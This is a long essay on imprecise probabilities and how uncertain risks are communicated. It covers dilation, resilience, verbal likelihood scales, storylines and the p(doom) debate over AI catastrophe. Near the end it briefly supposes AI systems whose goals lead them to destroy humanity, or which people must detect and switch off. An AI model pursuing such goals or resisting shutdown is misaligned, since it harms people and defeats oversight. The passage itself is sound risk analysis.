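Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, notes that the same reasoning works under other rules that settle each choice, such as a best-case rule that compares options by their highest expected values. But she thinks the reply is wrong about how people with ranges choose. Someone with a range for rain who is offered a bet that falls inside it is, she argues, like someone guessing whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets, who gives one answer but could easily have given the other. They may accept the bet on a whim at ten o'clock and refuse an identical one at five past. People who choose this way can't predict what they will do about bet B,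 so they can't think ahead as the reply requires.

Mahtani thinks a good rule must allow this wavering and still explain why no sensible person refuses both bets. Of the rules she considers, only those about plans and sequences might do this, and they still face the objection about Sally. But she doesn't conclude that Elga is right, because almost everyone wavers over some bets. If rational people never do, almost everyone is irrational in the everyday sense of the word.

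Other critics question how Elga moves from single choices to series of them. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, say that he treats choosing step by step as equivalent to choosing a whole plan at the start. That equivalence holds for people with exact probabilities but not for people with ranges.

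The dispute was still active in July 2026, when Vasco Grilo recommended Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. Grilo discussed an argument that the consequences of our actions are so uncertain that an impartial altruist has no justification for preferring any action to any other. The argument relies on credences being ranges, and Grilo isn't worried by it because he thinks they should be exact.

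A defender of ranges can say that nobody has to judge Elga's offers one at a time. Plenty of people would refuse either side of a bet on an unfamiliar sport, but would take both sides at once if the odds guaranteed a profit. A believer in exact credences can point out that anyone who takes both bets is acting just like a person with a credence of 50%. But if only bet A is offered, the person at 50% expects to win $2.50 and must accept, while the person with a range may decline. So Elga's case is strong against people who take each decision separately under a permissive rule, but much weaker against ranges in general.

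### Dilation

The philosopher Roger White made another argument against ranges, based on what happens to them when evidence arrives. Suppose you know nothing about whether a certain minor river is longer than 200 kilometres, and your range for the probability that it is runs from 10 to 90%. A friend who knows the answer paints over both sides of a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails. The friend then writes the true label, "longer" or "not longer", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "longer" facing up. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

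1. Before the toss, every member of your committee of probability functions puts heads at 50%. They disagree about the river, and their probabilities for "longer" run from 10 to 90%.
2. "Longer" can face up in two ways. Either the coin landed heads and the river is longer, or it landed tails and the river isn't. A member who gives "longer" a probability of c gives these cases c/2 and (1 − c)/2.
3. After seeing "longer", that member's probability for heads is therefore

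$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{“longer” faces up})=\frac{c/2}{c/2+(1-c)/2}=c$$

4. The members' probabilities for heads now run from 10 to 90%. If "not longer" had faced up, each member would have arrived at 1 − c, and the range would again be 10 to 90%.

Your exact 50% has become a range of 10 to 90%, and it would have whichever side you saw. White thinks this effect, called dilation, is absurd, because you knew the coin was fair, and a label that may or may not be true seems to give you no information about which side landed up. Dilation also conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says that people should already hold the opinion they expect to reach by learning more. On that principle, you should have given a fair coin a range of 10 to 90% before anyone tossed it.

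White's coin also shows why someone might pay to avoid information. Suppose a ticket costs £40 and pays £100 if the coin landed heads. Before you see the label, the ticket is worth £50 to you, a profit of £10. After you see it, the ticket's lowest expected value is £10, so under the worst-case rule you refuse to buy. If you know that you are about to see the label, you should therefore pay up to £10 to keep it covered. Someone with an exact probability, such as 80% for "longer", would buy if that label came up, expecting to make £40, and refuse otherwise. They would make £20 on average by looking first, compared with £10 by buying without looking. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value for people with exact probabilities who maximize expected value.

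Joyce defends the widening. Every committee member, except one at exactly 50% for the river, sees the label as evidence about the coin, and they disagree only about whether it favours heads or tails. You have also learned that the coin landed heads if and only if the river is longer, which the new ranges don't express. A £1 ticket on heads and a £1 ticket against "longer" would now pay exactly £1 between them. As with Ellsberg's urn, nobody could work that out from the ranges alone.

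Pedersen and Wheeler argue that such examples seem mysterious because of a confusion about independence. Dilation, in which learning about one event widens the range for another, can happen only if at least some members of the committee think the two events are connected. In White's example, the toss is independent of the river's length, but the visible label isn't independent of the toss.

They also think that dilation is sometimes exactly right. Suppose an engineer is sure that each of two safeguards has a 10% chance of being broken, but has no idea whether their failures are linked. If the engineer tests one and finds it broken, the probability that the other is broken goes from 10% to a range of 0 to 100%. If the first one works, the range is 0 to 11%. Either result turns the single number into a range because the unknown link now matters. Pedersen and Wheeler see that range as a useful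 warning, which an engineer who kept to 10% after finding the first safeguard broken would be ignoring.

White's coin is harder for them, and they try to satisfy both White and Joyce. In the version they discuss, a second coin of unknown bias replaces the river, and someone announces whether the two coins match. They agree with Joyce that the announcement and the fair coin are dependent, and with White that the announcement needn't change anyone's 50% probability for the fair coin.

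To show that keeping 50% does no harm, they describe a repeated game in which you bet €1 on what the coins show whenever they match. If you choose your guess by tossing another fair coin, your expected loss is zero, whatever the bias. If you guess in any other way and your opponent knows how, they can choose a bias that bankrupts you. However, someone who dilates and declines to bet also breaks even, so the game doesn't settle which approach is right. The compromise also has a drawback, because Pedersen and Wheeler need one set of probabilities to estimate the coin from the announcement and a different set to estimate the announcement from the coin.

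Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two other ways to avoid dilation, changing the rule for updating a credal set or allowing only sets that can't dilate. Both seem to have drawbacks. A rule that leaves out some of the evidence when updating the set's members departs from ordinary conditional probability. Allowing only sets that can't dilate would rule out the engineer's set, which accurately describes what the engineer knows.

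### Belief inertia

Belief inertia, the failure of a range of 0 to 100% to narrow, comes from the committee's most stubborn members. Suppose the question is how likely a coin is to land heads. One member begins as if they had already seen a million tails and a single head. After 100 real tosses that all land heads, that member's probability for heads is

$$\frac{1+100}{1{,}000{,}001+100}\approx 0.01\%$$

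However many heads come up, the bottom of the range stays at zero, because some members of the set began with enough imaginary tails to outweigh them. The top stays at 100% because other members began with millions of imaginary heads. A person who starts at exactly 50% and follows Laplace's rule of succession would be at 99% after 100 heads in a row.

The usual remedy is to limit how many imaginary tosses any member may begin with. If the limit is ten, the range after n real tosses is at most 10/(10 + n) wide, which is 9 percentage points after 100 tosses and 1 point after 1,000. But someone has to choose the limit, and the choice matters a great deal for a catastrophe. If a disaster hasn't happened in 80 years of records, a limit of ten imaginary years gives a probability for next year of between 0 and 10/90, or 11%. A limit of two gives a range from 0 to 2/82, or 2.4%. The top of the published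 range therefore depends on a setting that few readers will see, even though the evidence is the same in both cases.

Advocates of exact probabilities also have to choose a starting point, so they have no clear advantage here. Seamus Bradley compares the two approaches on whether credences fit together, whether people can learn from evidence, and whether the answer stays the same when a problem's presentation changes in irrelevant ways. He calls belief inertia a major alleged problem for ranges, but concludes that some kinds of imprecise probability do better overall than exact probabilities.

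### One decision, one average

The argument is simpler for forecasters who do have weights for the possible values of a probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and a second-order distribution f describes the forecaster's uncertainty about its probability q. The expected loss is

$$\int_0^1 qL\,f(q)\,dq \;=\; L\int_0^1 q\,f(q)\,dq \;=\; L\,\bar q$$

where q̄ is the average of the distribution. Nothing else about the distribution appears in the answer. Imagine three forecasters. One is sure that the probability is 3%, one thinks it equally likely to be 1% or 5%, and one gives a 70% chance that it is zero and a 30% chance that it is 10%. All three have an average of 3%, so if the loss is 100 units, they should all buy a precaution that costs 2.5 and refuse one that costs 3.5. For a reader with that one decision to make, "3%" is enough.

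The spread matters again if the decision can wait. Suppose the catastrophe would cost 100, the precaution costs 2.5, and a study could reveal the true probability. A forecaster who thinks 1% and 5% are equally likely would then skip the precaution at 1%, for an expected loss of 1, and buy it at 5%, for a cost of 2.5. The average is 1.75, compared with 2.5 for buying the precaution now, so the study is worth up to 0.75. A forecaster who is sure of 3% would buy the precaution anyway, so the study is worth nothing to them.

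The loss also has to be the same whichever probability is correct. If the probability is equally likely to be 1%, with a loss of 50, or 5%, with a loss of 150, the expected loss is 4, but multiplying the average probability by the average loss gives only 3. The average probability isn't enough either when the same unknown probability applies year after year.

People who hold a credal interval will object that the formula assumes a set of weights, which they lack. Supporters of single numbers often reply that every decision implies a number anyway, but one decision implies only a limit. Someone who buys a precaution for 3 units against a loss of 100 has acted as if the probability were at least 3%. An agency makes hundreds of such decisions, however, and together they narrow the range. If it buys every precaution that is justified at a probability of 4% and none that requires 5%, it is using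 a figure between the two, whether or not it publishes one.

### A number and its resilience

Gregory Lewis, in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, thinks people are right to avoid sounding surer than they are, but shouldn't do it by saying "roughly 10%" or "pretty unlikely" when their best guess is 12%. He recommends that they state the 12% and say how resilient it is, meaning how much they expect it to change with more evidence.

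He describes two ways to do this. One is to give a standard error or an interval, which works best for quantities that somebody will eventually measure. The other is to predict how far the estimate is from a better one. A forecaster might say "0.37, and an hour's thought might move it by a factor of 2", or give a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan this year and expect five more hours' work to shift it by 6 points. In another of his examples, the better estimate is the median of a group of excellent forecasters. The forecaster says 12% and is 95% sure that this median would be between 0 and 45%. A reader who saw only "0 to 45%" would probably not guess 12%.

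Asteroid 2024 YR4 shows the value of stating when the answer is expected as well as the probability. When NASA put the probability of impact at 3.1%, anyone who understood the orbit calculations knew that enough further observations would move it to nearly zero or nearly 100%. A range of 0 to 100% for the final probability would have been accurate but useless. People who were told "3.1%, and we expect to know within months" would have known how worried to be and when to check again.

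A forecaster who uses this method has to watch the arithmetic. People with coherent beliefs can't expect their own estimate to rise, or they would have raised it already, so the possible later values must average out to the present one. Doubling 0.37 gives 0.74, and halving it gives 0.185. If the two were equally likely, the average would be 0.46. For the statement to be coherent, the fall has to be twice as likely as the rise:

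$$\tfrac13\times 0.74+\tfrac23\times 0.185=0.37$$

Few readers would work this out from "a factor of 2", and a careful publisher would say it.

People can test a statement of resilience in a way they can't test a credal interval, which is a major practical advantage. A forecaster who expects five more hours of work to move their estimate by 6 points can do the work and see how far it moves. After a few dozen such predictions, it will be clear whether they know how firm their estimates are.

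Lewis also objects that rounding distorts later calculations. If 12% is rounded to 10%, any product that uses it is a sixth too low. The error is larger when several rounded numbers are multiplied together. Three steps that each have a probability of 14% have a combined probability of 0.27%, but rounding each step to 10% gives 0.1%. Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe often multiply several steps in this way.

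He also says that rounding a percentage to the nearest ten loses half the information. This is technically correct, because choosing one of 100 values takes about 6.6 bits and choosing one of ten takes 3.3. But it makes rounding sound worse than it is, because the tens digit of a probability matters more than the ones digit.

Some people who like the idea of resilience still prefer to publish ranges, because several numbers feel equally justified to them or because a range is quicker to say and easier for a general audience. Others use "30 to 50%" as shorthand for where they expect their credence to end up after more thought, which is consistent with having an exact credence of 37% now. Their range shows how resilient the estimate is but omits the estimate itself, so they could add the 37% without losing anything.

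### What rounding costs

Most of the evidence on whether the extra digits carry real information comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events over several years. To make nearly 900,000 of these forecasts vaguer, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues sorted them into bins like the ranges that words such as "unlikely" stand for, then replaced each forecast with a single value for its bin. They recalculated accuracy using the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

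Gregory Lewis combines these results with a second paper on rounded forecasts. When the researchers rounded the forecasts into seven bins, everyone's scores got significantly worse, even those of mediocre forecasters. Rounding to the nearest 10 percentage points significantly hurt only the scores of superforecasters, the tournament's best performers, and rounding to the nearest 5 points didn't significantly hurt even theirs. The losses were larger for better forecasters and with three bins rather than seven. For a typical forecaster, rounding into seven bins worsened the score by only about 1%.

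Defenders of round numbers can fairly say that a 1% loss is tiny. Lewis answers that a loss too small for a statistical test to detect isn't zero, and that rounding can't reliably improve a forecast that contains real information. He gives the example of a forecaster who can't decide between 10% and 15%, leans towards 10%, and says 12%. Rounding to 10% discards that leaning. If a decision depends on whether the figure is 10% or 12%, that is a reason to work harder on the figure, or to use the unrounded one if there is no time.

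The study is stronger evidence against bands and vague words than against ranges in general, because the researchers never tested whether people given "1 to 10%" do worse than people given "4%". But official risk bands round probabilities, and a reader who takes the midpoint of the UK register's 5–25% band will treat every risk in it as 15%.

The results are also weak evidence about very small probabilities, where most catastrophe estimates lie. Forecasters in the tournament mostly judged events that might well have happened within months, and the Brier score barely penalizes errors near zero. On average, forecasting q for an event with true probability p adds (q − p)² to the forecaster's score. Forecasting 10% when the true probability is 12% therefore adds 0.0004, while forecasting 0.1% when it is 1% adds only 0.00008, even though it understates the danger tenfold.

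Under a logarithmic score, the other common rule, the order reverses, and the tenfold error receives nearly seven times the penalty of the small one. So the finding that rounding to the nearest 5 points does no detectable harm doesn't justify rounding 1% down to zero. It also doesn't show that people can tell 0.1% from 0.2%. Showing that would take thousands of forecasts about rare events, and nobody has nearly that many for catastrophes.

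### Does "12.4%" imply expertise?

One objection to exact figures is that they can make a speaker sound better informed than they are. A man who hears in a pub that there is a 12.4% chance of famine in Sudan will reasonably assume from the exactness of the figure that the speaker has studied Sudan. He may even trust it over the "about 10%" of someone who knows the country well. Philosophers of language call what a listener infers from the way a speaker puts things a conversational implicature. Adding a note about resilience may not cancel it, and people who remember the number may forget the note.

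Gregory Lewis argues that listeners tend to hold on to whatever number they hear first, so it might as well be the more accurate one. He prefers "roughly 12%", with an explanation of how far it might move, to a bare "12%". The resilience figure needn't be exact, and "several percent" will often do, but he wants it to be a quantity, because a listener can't tell from "roughly 10%" whether 30% is out of the question. He accepts that if listeners will take "12%" as accurate to the nearest point whatever the speaker adds, "roughly 10%" may leave them closer to what the speaker thinks. When the stakes are high enough, he still thinks the longer explanation is worth the trouble.

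The objection to exact figures is strongest against the last digit, which a publisher can drop with little loss. Rounding 12.4% to 12% changes the expected loss by about 3%, but replacing 0.4% with "under 1%" lets readers imagine a risk more than twice as large, or one of almost nothing. For most catastrophes the uncertainty is between figures like 0.3% and 3%, and a forecaster can choose between those without claiming to know further digits. How strongly an exact figure suggests expertise, and whether a note about resilience removes that impression, are empirical questions, and neither side had data when Lewis and his critics argued over them.

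## The case for words, scenarios or no figure at all

Publishers who think any figure sounds too authoritative can leave numbers out of the sentence most people will read. They can use a word such as "unlikely" and define it elsewhere, describe how a catastrophe could unfold without saying how probable it is, or decline to estimate its probability.

### Words with fixed meanings

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's scale of likelihood terms for the scientists who write its reports. The 2016 edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* contained a shorter scale for intelligence analysts.

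| IPCC term | Probability | NATO term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | | |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Highly likely | over 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 60–90% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Even chance | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 10–40% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Highly unlikely | under 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | | |

The terms on the IPCC's scale overlap, so its authors can call an event with a probability of 0.5% unlikely, very unlikely or exceptionally unlikely, depending on how much they choose to claim. NATO's bands don't overlap, and their boundaries differ from the IPCC's. An event with a probability of 63% would be "likely" to a NATO analyst and "about as likely as not" to an IPCC author.

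The main reason to use a scale is that nobody otherwise knows whether two analysts who write "probable" mean the same thing. According to the UK government, its Defence Intelligence service developed a yardstick in the early 2000s, and analysts across the country's intelligence agencies now use an updated version with seven ranges so that officials understand how likely an event is. The IPCC also has to get many authors to agree, and scientists who would give different numbers can still agree on a word. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) explain in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* that the IPCC chose words partly because some events are ambiguous and the sources of uncertainty are hard to measure.

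Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer numbers to words. If authors have enough information, they should give a full probability distribution or a range such as 90–95% instead of the words. They should also rate their "confidence" in a finding separately, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. They should normally attach a likelihood only to findings with high or very high confidence. And they shouldn't write "about as likely as not" when they don't know the probability, because the phrase means a probability of 33 to 66%, which needs evidence. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC reports from 2018 and 2019, notes complaints that authors had applied these rules inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remained unclear.

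Publishers also like words for a less respectable reason, because a vague forecast is easier to write and harder to prove wrong. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them as numbers.

For catastrophes, the worst feature of these scales is that the bottom band is so wide. NATO's "highly unlikely" covers both 9% and one in a million. If the event would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 90,000 in the first case and one in the second.

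### How readers interpret the words

Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the IPCC's terms as the authors intend. They recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, who read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the wording. One group had no guidance. A second could open the IPCC's table at any time. A third saw the IPCC's range printed beside the word in every sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

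| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, word alone | Median reading, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

The "word alone" column combines the first two groups because access to the table made little difference. Among people with no guidance, only 6% of the ranges they gave for these four terms lay entirely within the IPCC's, compared with 13.5% among people who could look at the table. This is a strict test, since someone who thought "likely" meant 60 to 90% would fail it. But 53% of the best estimates in these two groups were also outside the IPCC's range, compared with 41% when the sentence included the range.

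Readers mostly erred towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of them thought "very likely" meant less than 70%, so Budescu and colleagues worried that the public would underestimate climate change. The same tendency exaggerates remote dangers. A typical reader who saw only the words took "very unlikely" to mean about one in three.

Some of the confusion at the bottom of the scale may have come from the wording of the test. To get enough examples, the researchers rewrote "likely" statements as "unlikely" ones, such as a sentence saying it was unlikely that future cyclones "will not become more intense". They rewrote all three "unlikely" sentences this way, but kept the IPCC's own wording for two of the three "very unlikely" sentences. They also found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

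Readers responded to the width of the printed range. Among those who saw narrower ranges, 39% of people's own ranges lay within the IPCC's, compared with 22% among those who saw the full ones. Budescu and colleagues therefore recommend printing a range beside every term and adjusting it to the evidence, so one finding might be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)". In a later study with readers in 24 countries, some of the same researchers again found that people understood the terms better with the numbers beside them.

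### What "unlikely" implies

Words also affect what readers think about the science. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reported eight experiments, with 4,150 participants, that compared "unlikely" with positive phrases such as "there is a small probability". People asked to complete "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because …" nearly always chose a reason against a flood, such as distance from the river, while most people given "a small possibility" chose a reason why a flood might happen.

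In an experiment with 481 UK residents, people took "unlikely" to mean 24% on average and "a small possibility" to mean 19%. But when asked to imagine a television discussion in which a climate scientist called a 3°C rise "unlikely", 48% thought that this scientist disagreed with the others, and 22% thought so when the scientist called it "a small possibility". The participants also looked at a graph of model results and chose a rise in sea level that fitted the phrase. With "unlikely", 60% chose a rise that no model had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility".

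Another 802 people each read one of four IPCC statements about 3°C of warming and estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree with it.

| Statement about reaching 3°C | Scientists expected to agree | Readers who focused on its happening |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | 42 | 34% |
| "A small probability" | 59 | 75% |
| "A 10–33% probability" | 62 | 79% |
| "Likely" that warming will not reach it | 40 | 39% |

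Juanchich and colleagues recommend "a small probability" over "unlikely" for outcomes that have scientific support. They explain that people tend to say "unlikely" when they are contradicting someone, so a listener who hears it can sensibly guess that somebody holds the opposite view. "Unlikely" can still be right for a claim that deserves to be dismissed, such as the idea that current climate change is natural.

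The effect varied with the subject. It was large for a headline about temperatures in Australia, small for one about rainfall in Africa, and absent for a projection of high temperatures based on high emissions. It is also uncertain whether the wording changed how worried people were. It made no difference in the experiment with 802 people, but in the next one people were more concerned about "a small probability". All the participants were members of the public, and officials who read IPCC reports for work may react differently. A plain numerical range did as well as the best phrase, which is the most awkward result for supporters of words.

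### Storylines

Some scientists think too little is known about the most extreme outcomes to describe their probability even in words. In 2018 the meteorologist Theodore Shepherd and colleagues proposed that climate scientists instead describe storylines, which are physically consistent accounts of how events could unfold, with no probability attached.

In its 2021 report, the IPCC used both a range and a scenario to describe future sea level rise. It put the likely rise by 2100 at 0.63 to 1.01 metres if emissions are very high. It also said it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists don't understand ice sheets well enough. It described what would have to happen for the sea to rise that much, including the early break-up of the floating ice shelves around Antarctica, the collapse of the ice cliffs behind them, and faster ice loss from Greenland.

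An engineer can use such an account to check whether a barrier designed for 1 metre could be raised to cope with 2. Scientists can work out which early signs to monitor. People who disagree about how probable the collapse is may still agree about what would cause it. (Emergency planners use reasonable worst cases for similar purposes, though the UK's assessors do attach probabilities to theirs.)

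The main drawback of storylines alone is that they don't show whether a precaution is worth its price. In the earlier example, the precaution was worth buying only if the probability was above 3%, and a detailed description of the loss doesn't help establish that. A government with ten storylines and enough money to prepare for two must also rank them somehow. If it ranks them partly by how plausible they seem, it is using rough probabilities without writing them down.

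A vivid story can also distort those rough probabilities, because added details make it more believable but less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The average answers were 0.14% for the first event and 0.47% for the second, although the second can't happen without the first.

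Readers may also mistake a scenario for a prediction. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of how AI might surpass people, with one ending in which it wipes them out. Many readers took the title as a forecast of the date, though the writers' median estimates were later.

Stories and probabilities can be combined. Cappelen and colleagues, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If neither happens, powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and switch off the systems that do. A catastrophe requires all four to fail, so a reader can estimate the probability of each failure, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply. Putting each failure at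 50% gives about a 6% chance of catastrophe, and putting each at 80% gives about 41%. Because each step has its own estimate, two people can see which steps they disagree about.

### The dispute over p(doom)

Sometimes the best an assessor can do is give no figure. Under the rules of Mastrandrea and colleagues, if scientists know little about the processes that determine a quantity, IPCC authors should describe the evidence and the level of agreement, explain what the quantity depends on, and give neither a probability nor a level of confidence.

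Many people think AI catastrophe is a case of this kind, and would like others to stop asking for a "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI will cause one. One complaint is that "doom" can refer to several outcomes. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean any of them. Critics argue that a vague statement such as "I'm worried about AI" does less harm, because nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

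Another complaint is that the estimates are too far apart to be useful. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the total risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events, the median was less than one in ten million.

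In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

1. They can point to a record of similar cases, but extinction by AI has none.
2. They can rely on a trusted theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.
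3. They can point to their own record. But a good record on elections wouldn't make anyone believe a forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's record may not reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. One reports it, and the other does too but never says less than 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which is better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. The totals are this large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all about fairly probable events. If both answered the same roughly one thousand questions, about events with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, that would be enough under either score. People can therefore be tested on rare events, but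 the harder problem is that skill with rare storms or bankruptcies may not carry over to AI.

The tournament's later results partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Among the experts, the institute found no meaningful relationship between accuracy on short-term questions and estimates of long-term risk, so the short-term results gave no reason to trust one camp over the other. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the risk estimates are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. However, the tournament's forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the superforecasters had given about a 2% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts about 9%.

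Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using p(doom) to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. They don't object to private forecasts of extinction, or to official use of forecasts about things like AI's economic effects. They would rather have policies that help whatever the risk turns out to be. One reader replied that the uncertainty also applies to their claim that restrictions are unnecessary, because nobody can show that the risk is low either, and a government that turns down a precaution is acting as if it were. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this objection. They argue that people who want government to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates, while their opponents needn't. Much of the dispute depends on whether one accepts that principle for a danger that could kill everyone.

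The third complaint is that p(doom) leaves out what people will do about the danger, or includes it without saying so. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the probability of catastrophe is 40% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act firmly, and that there is an 80% chance that they will act. The overall figure is

$$0.8\times 5\%+0.2\times 40\%=12\%$$

A minister who takes 12% to be the risk of doing nothing will underestimate that risk more than threefold. If the minister then does nothing because the figure is low, the forecast will have helped to raise the risk above 12%. A second forecaster who thinks that government action makes no difference could also say 12% but would give the opposite advice.

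Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers compared AI with asteroids and climate change. Astronomers can state the probability of an impact if nobody intervenes, and climate scientists can project warming without any new policies. With AI, it is hard to define doing nothing, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of building a product that works. The phrase "developed unimpeded" in the Harvard audience's question was an attempt to specify this condition. A forecaster can also publish both conditional figures, here 40% and 5%, so the minister can see what action would achieve. The objection matters less for a private citizen, whose choices barely change the overall probability.

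### What a rough figure can do

Defenders of p(doom) accept most of this but reply that even a rough figure distinguishes a 1% risk from a 50% risk, which would lead to opposite decisions about the precaution in the earlier example. An expert who calls the risk "serious" could mean either. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball debated AI policy, Tegmark's figure was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%. Different definitions of "doom" can hardly account for a gap that large, and the gap explains much of their disagreement about what governments should do.

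Public statements without figures don't show how likely their signers think a catastrophe is. In October 2025 a large group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. A signature shows that a person supports this policy, but someone who puts the danger at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% could both reasonably sign.

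The reply works best when the figure is a report of one person's opinion. It is weaker when an official wants to know the actual risk, because some of the AI experts in the middle range of 0.25% to 12% would buy the precaution and others wouldn't. Asking more experts for rough figures would describe the disagreement more accurately but wouldn't settle it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the numbers don't even convey opinions well. Their example is Lina Khan, who as head of the US Federal Trade Commission claimed to be an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve "optimist" for a figure about a thousand times lower. The example can also support asking for the number, because if Khan had said only "I'm an optimist", most listeners would have assumed a much smaller figure than 15%.

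## How readers turn a range into a level of risk

A reader who has to act on "1 to 10%" usually first reduces it to something close to a single figure. In the earlier example, where the precaution was worth buying only if the probability was above 3%, someone who reads the range as 1% will skip it, and someone who takes the midpoint or the top will buy it. Psychologists and economists have tested how people choose this figure, mostly with pollution, medicines and the weather rather than catastrophes.

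### The shopping mall experiment

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, recruited 646 people at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, and asked them to imagine having to move to one of two areas. Pollution in both areas could cause a disease, either a non-fatal nerve disease or a cancer of the lymph system. A computer showed one known risk for Area B and two studies with different results for Area A, such as 150 and 200 cases per million people. It then adjusted the risk in Area B until the person thought the two areas were equally bad.

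The two areas were otherwise the same, and both were safer than the place where the person lived. Viscusi and Magat (1991) explain in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Risk Communication*, a draft report on the same experiment for the US Environmental Protection Agency, that they wanted to avoid alarming people with an increase in risk.

Someone who gives the two studies equal weight will settle on 175 per million, the midpoint of 150 and 200. The researchers also used a second pair, 110 and 240, with the same midpoint, so only the gap between the studies changed. The figures are probabilities of falling ill, so the experiment is about uncertain probabilities, not uncertain outcomes.

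When the two studies' estimates were 150 and 200, the mean answer was 178, slightly above the midpoint of 175. When they were 110 and 240, the midpoint was the same, but the mean answer was 191, which is 9% above it. Of the 58 people who saw the wider pair, 13 answered 240, as if they had ignored the lower estimate.

The mean doesn't describe the typical reader well here. Most people answered near the middle, and about a fifth gave the worst figure they saw. The median for the wider pair was 180, and the 45 people who gave an answer other than 240 had a mean of about 177.

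### When the higher figure comes last

Both of those groups read the lower figure first. When the researchers showed 240 and then 110 to another 29 people, the mean answer fell to 170, below the midpoint. Only one person answered 240, and four answered 110. The researchers also told some groups that the second study was more recent.

| Cases per million, in the order shown | Mean answer, no dates given | Mean answer, second study more recent |
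|---|---|---|
| 150, then 200 | 178 | 182 |
| 200, then 150 | 178 | 174 |
| *Average of the two orders* | *178* | *178* |
| 110, then 240 | 191 | 197 |
| 240, then 110 | 170 | 159 |
| *Average of the two orders* | *181* | *178* |

The wider gap made almost no difference to people's answers once the two orders were averaged to cancel the effect of which figure came last. It added about 3 cases per million without dates, which could easily be chance in groups this small, and nothing with dates. Reversing the order of the wider pair moved the mean by 21 per million without dates and by 38 with them. This is a serious problem for the simple claim that wider ranges alarm people, because if a wide gap were alarming in itself, people would give higher answers in both orders.

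The answers can also be expressed as a weight w on the second study. For 110 followed by 240, the mean answer implies

$$191=(1-w)\times 110+w\times 240,\qquad w=\frac{191-110}{240-110}\approx 0.62$$

For 240 followed by 110, the weight on the second study is 0.54. When the studies are dated, the two weights rise to 0.67 and 0.62, which fits Viscusi and Magat's summary that people gave a later study about twice as much weight as an earlier one. Giving the later study more weight can be sensible, because it may have used better methods. Favoring the second study is harder to defend when people aren't told which came first, though the researchers suspected that they assumed an order anyway.

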